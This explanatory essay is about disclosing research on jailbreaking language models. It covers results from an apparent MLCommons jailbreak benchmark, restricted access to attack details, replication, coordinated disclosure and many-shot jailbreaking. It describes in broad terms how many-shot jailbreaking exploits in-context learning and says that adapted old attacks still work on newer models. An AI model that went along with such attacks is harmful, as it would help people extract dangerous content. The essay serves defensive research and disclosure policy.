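MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks for AI, withheld most details of its attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from hate to weapons of mass destruction. The researchers sent every request unaltered, then rewrote it with known jailbreak techniques and sent it again. The results cover 11 techniques. The researchers excluded a twelfth because of a problem with the judge.

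Unsafe answers made up 11.08% of responses to the plain requests and 18.65% of responses under attack. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

The gap varied widely between systems. It was about 21 points for the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer. If the overall average weights all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must have averaged a gap of about zero. Three of these larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made more mistakes in one condition than the other. Maple and colleagues treat the effect of size as tentative because they tested so few systems.

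The table shows how MLCommons divided its material.

| Material | Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories, with results averaged over all systems | The specific techniques, prompts, templates, code and settings |
| Systems | Each one's overall grade and resilience gap | Each one's results by type of harm or type of attack |
| Judge | Scoring rules and measured error rates | The models it uses, their prompts and the decision thresholds |

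MLCommons based these decisions on the worst realistic harm from each item, because it can't take back what it publishes. It considered how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, specialists advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons plans to publish them later.

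MLCommons won't publish results for named systems until it can include margins of error. The current judge makes more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable and tends to label safe answers as unsafe. Accuracy is partly a safety question because a wrong result for a named system could mislead the system's users or direct attackers to it.

MLCommons also had a scientific reason to keep the prompts private. Developers can train a model to refuse published test prompts, which raises its score without making it more robust. Some benchmarks, such as JailbreakBench, instead require publication so that anyone can reproduce a result.

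### Replication, defence and misuse

Researchers have corrected several claims about jailbreaks because they could examine or repeat the original attacks. Souly and colleagues corrected a claim about a translation attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues corrected an unfair comparison between two methods. An outsider who reads only MLCommons' averages can't make such checks.

Controlled review can replace some of this scrutiny. MLCommons reserves the prompts, answers and human labels for auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer from outside the consortium would be more independent. A capable student or a small company may also struggle to qualify as trusted and get access.

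Publishing an attack also helps defenders. After Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, researchers at other institutions developed the fine-tuning method and the added refusal that weakened the attack in Llama models. Later papers report these benefits, but people who misuse a published attack rarely report doing so, so the public record may make publishing attacks look better than it is.

Private notice before publication can reduce the conflict. Suppose companies need three months to add a safeguard and attackers would take nine months to find the weakness themselves. If researchers publish at once, the products are exposed for three months. If they tell the companies privately and publish three months later, attackers learn of the weakness only when the safeguard is ready. But if attackers would find it after one month, the products are exposed for two months even with private notice,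 and users don't know to be careful.

### When there is no patch

Software companies usually fix a security flaw without removing a feature that people want, so researchers can agree to stay silent until it is fixed. Many-shot jailbreaking has no equivalent fix, because the attack uses the same ability that lets a model learn a harmless task from examples. Advance notice gave other developers time to add safeguards around that ability, but there was no date by which they could consider the weakness fixed.

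An agreed delay is still useful in such a case if companies use it to improve their classifiers, account checks or safety training. It should have a fixed end, because researchers who wait for a complete fix may wait indefinitely, and other companies would keep selling longer context windows without knowing what to test.

How much researchers should withhold depends on how simple the attack is. Someone can try many-shot jailbreaking after reading a one-sentence description of it, so keeping the original prompts private does little to prevent misuse. If an attack took a team months of automated search to find, publishing the prompts and code would save an attacker most of that work. Researchers can instead publish how often the attack succeeded and which safeguards it defeated, and share the rest only with people who can help fix those safeguards.

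Open models are the hardest to fix after release. Maple and colleagues count weaknesses in models that nobody can patch centrally among the most dangerous to disclose. Warning the developer can improve only the next version, so the best time to run the attack is before the developer releases the weights, when what it finds can still delay the release.

An attack that newer models refuse may still be useful to attackers, who can adapt it. For example, Polyakov and Kuznetsov's reframed version of an old attack still worked on some requests to GPT-5.4. Researchers should therefore test variations of old attack prompts on current models before deciding that the prompts are safe to publish.
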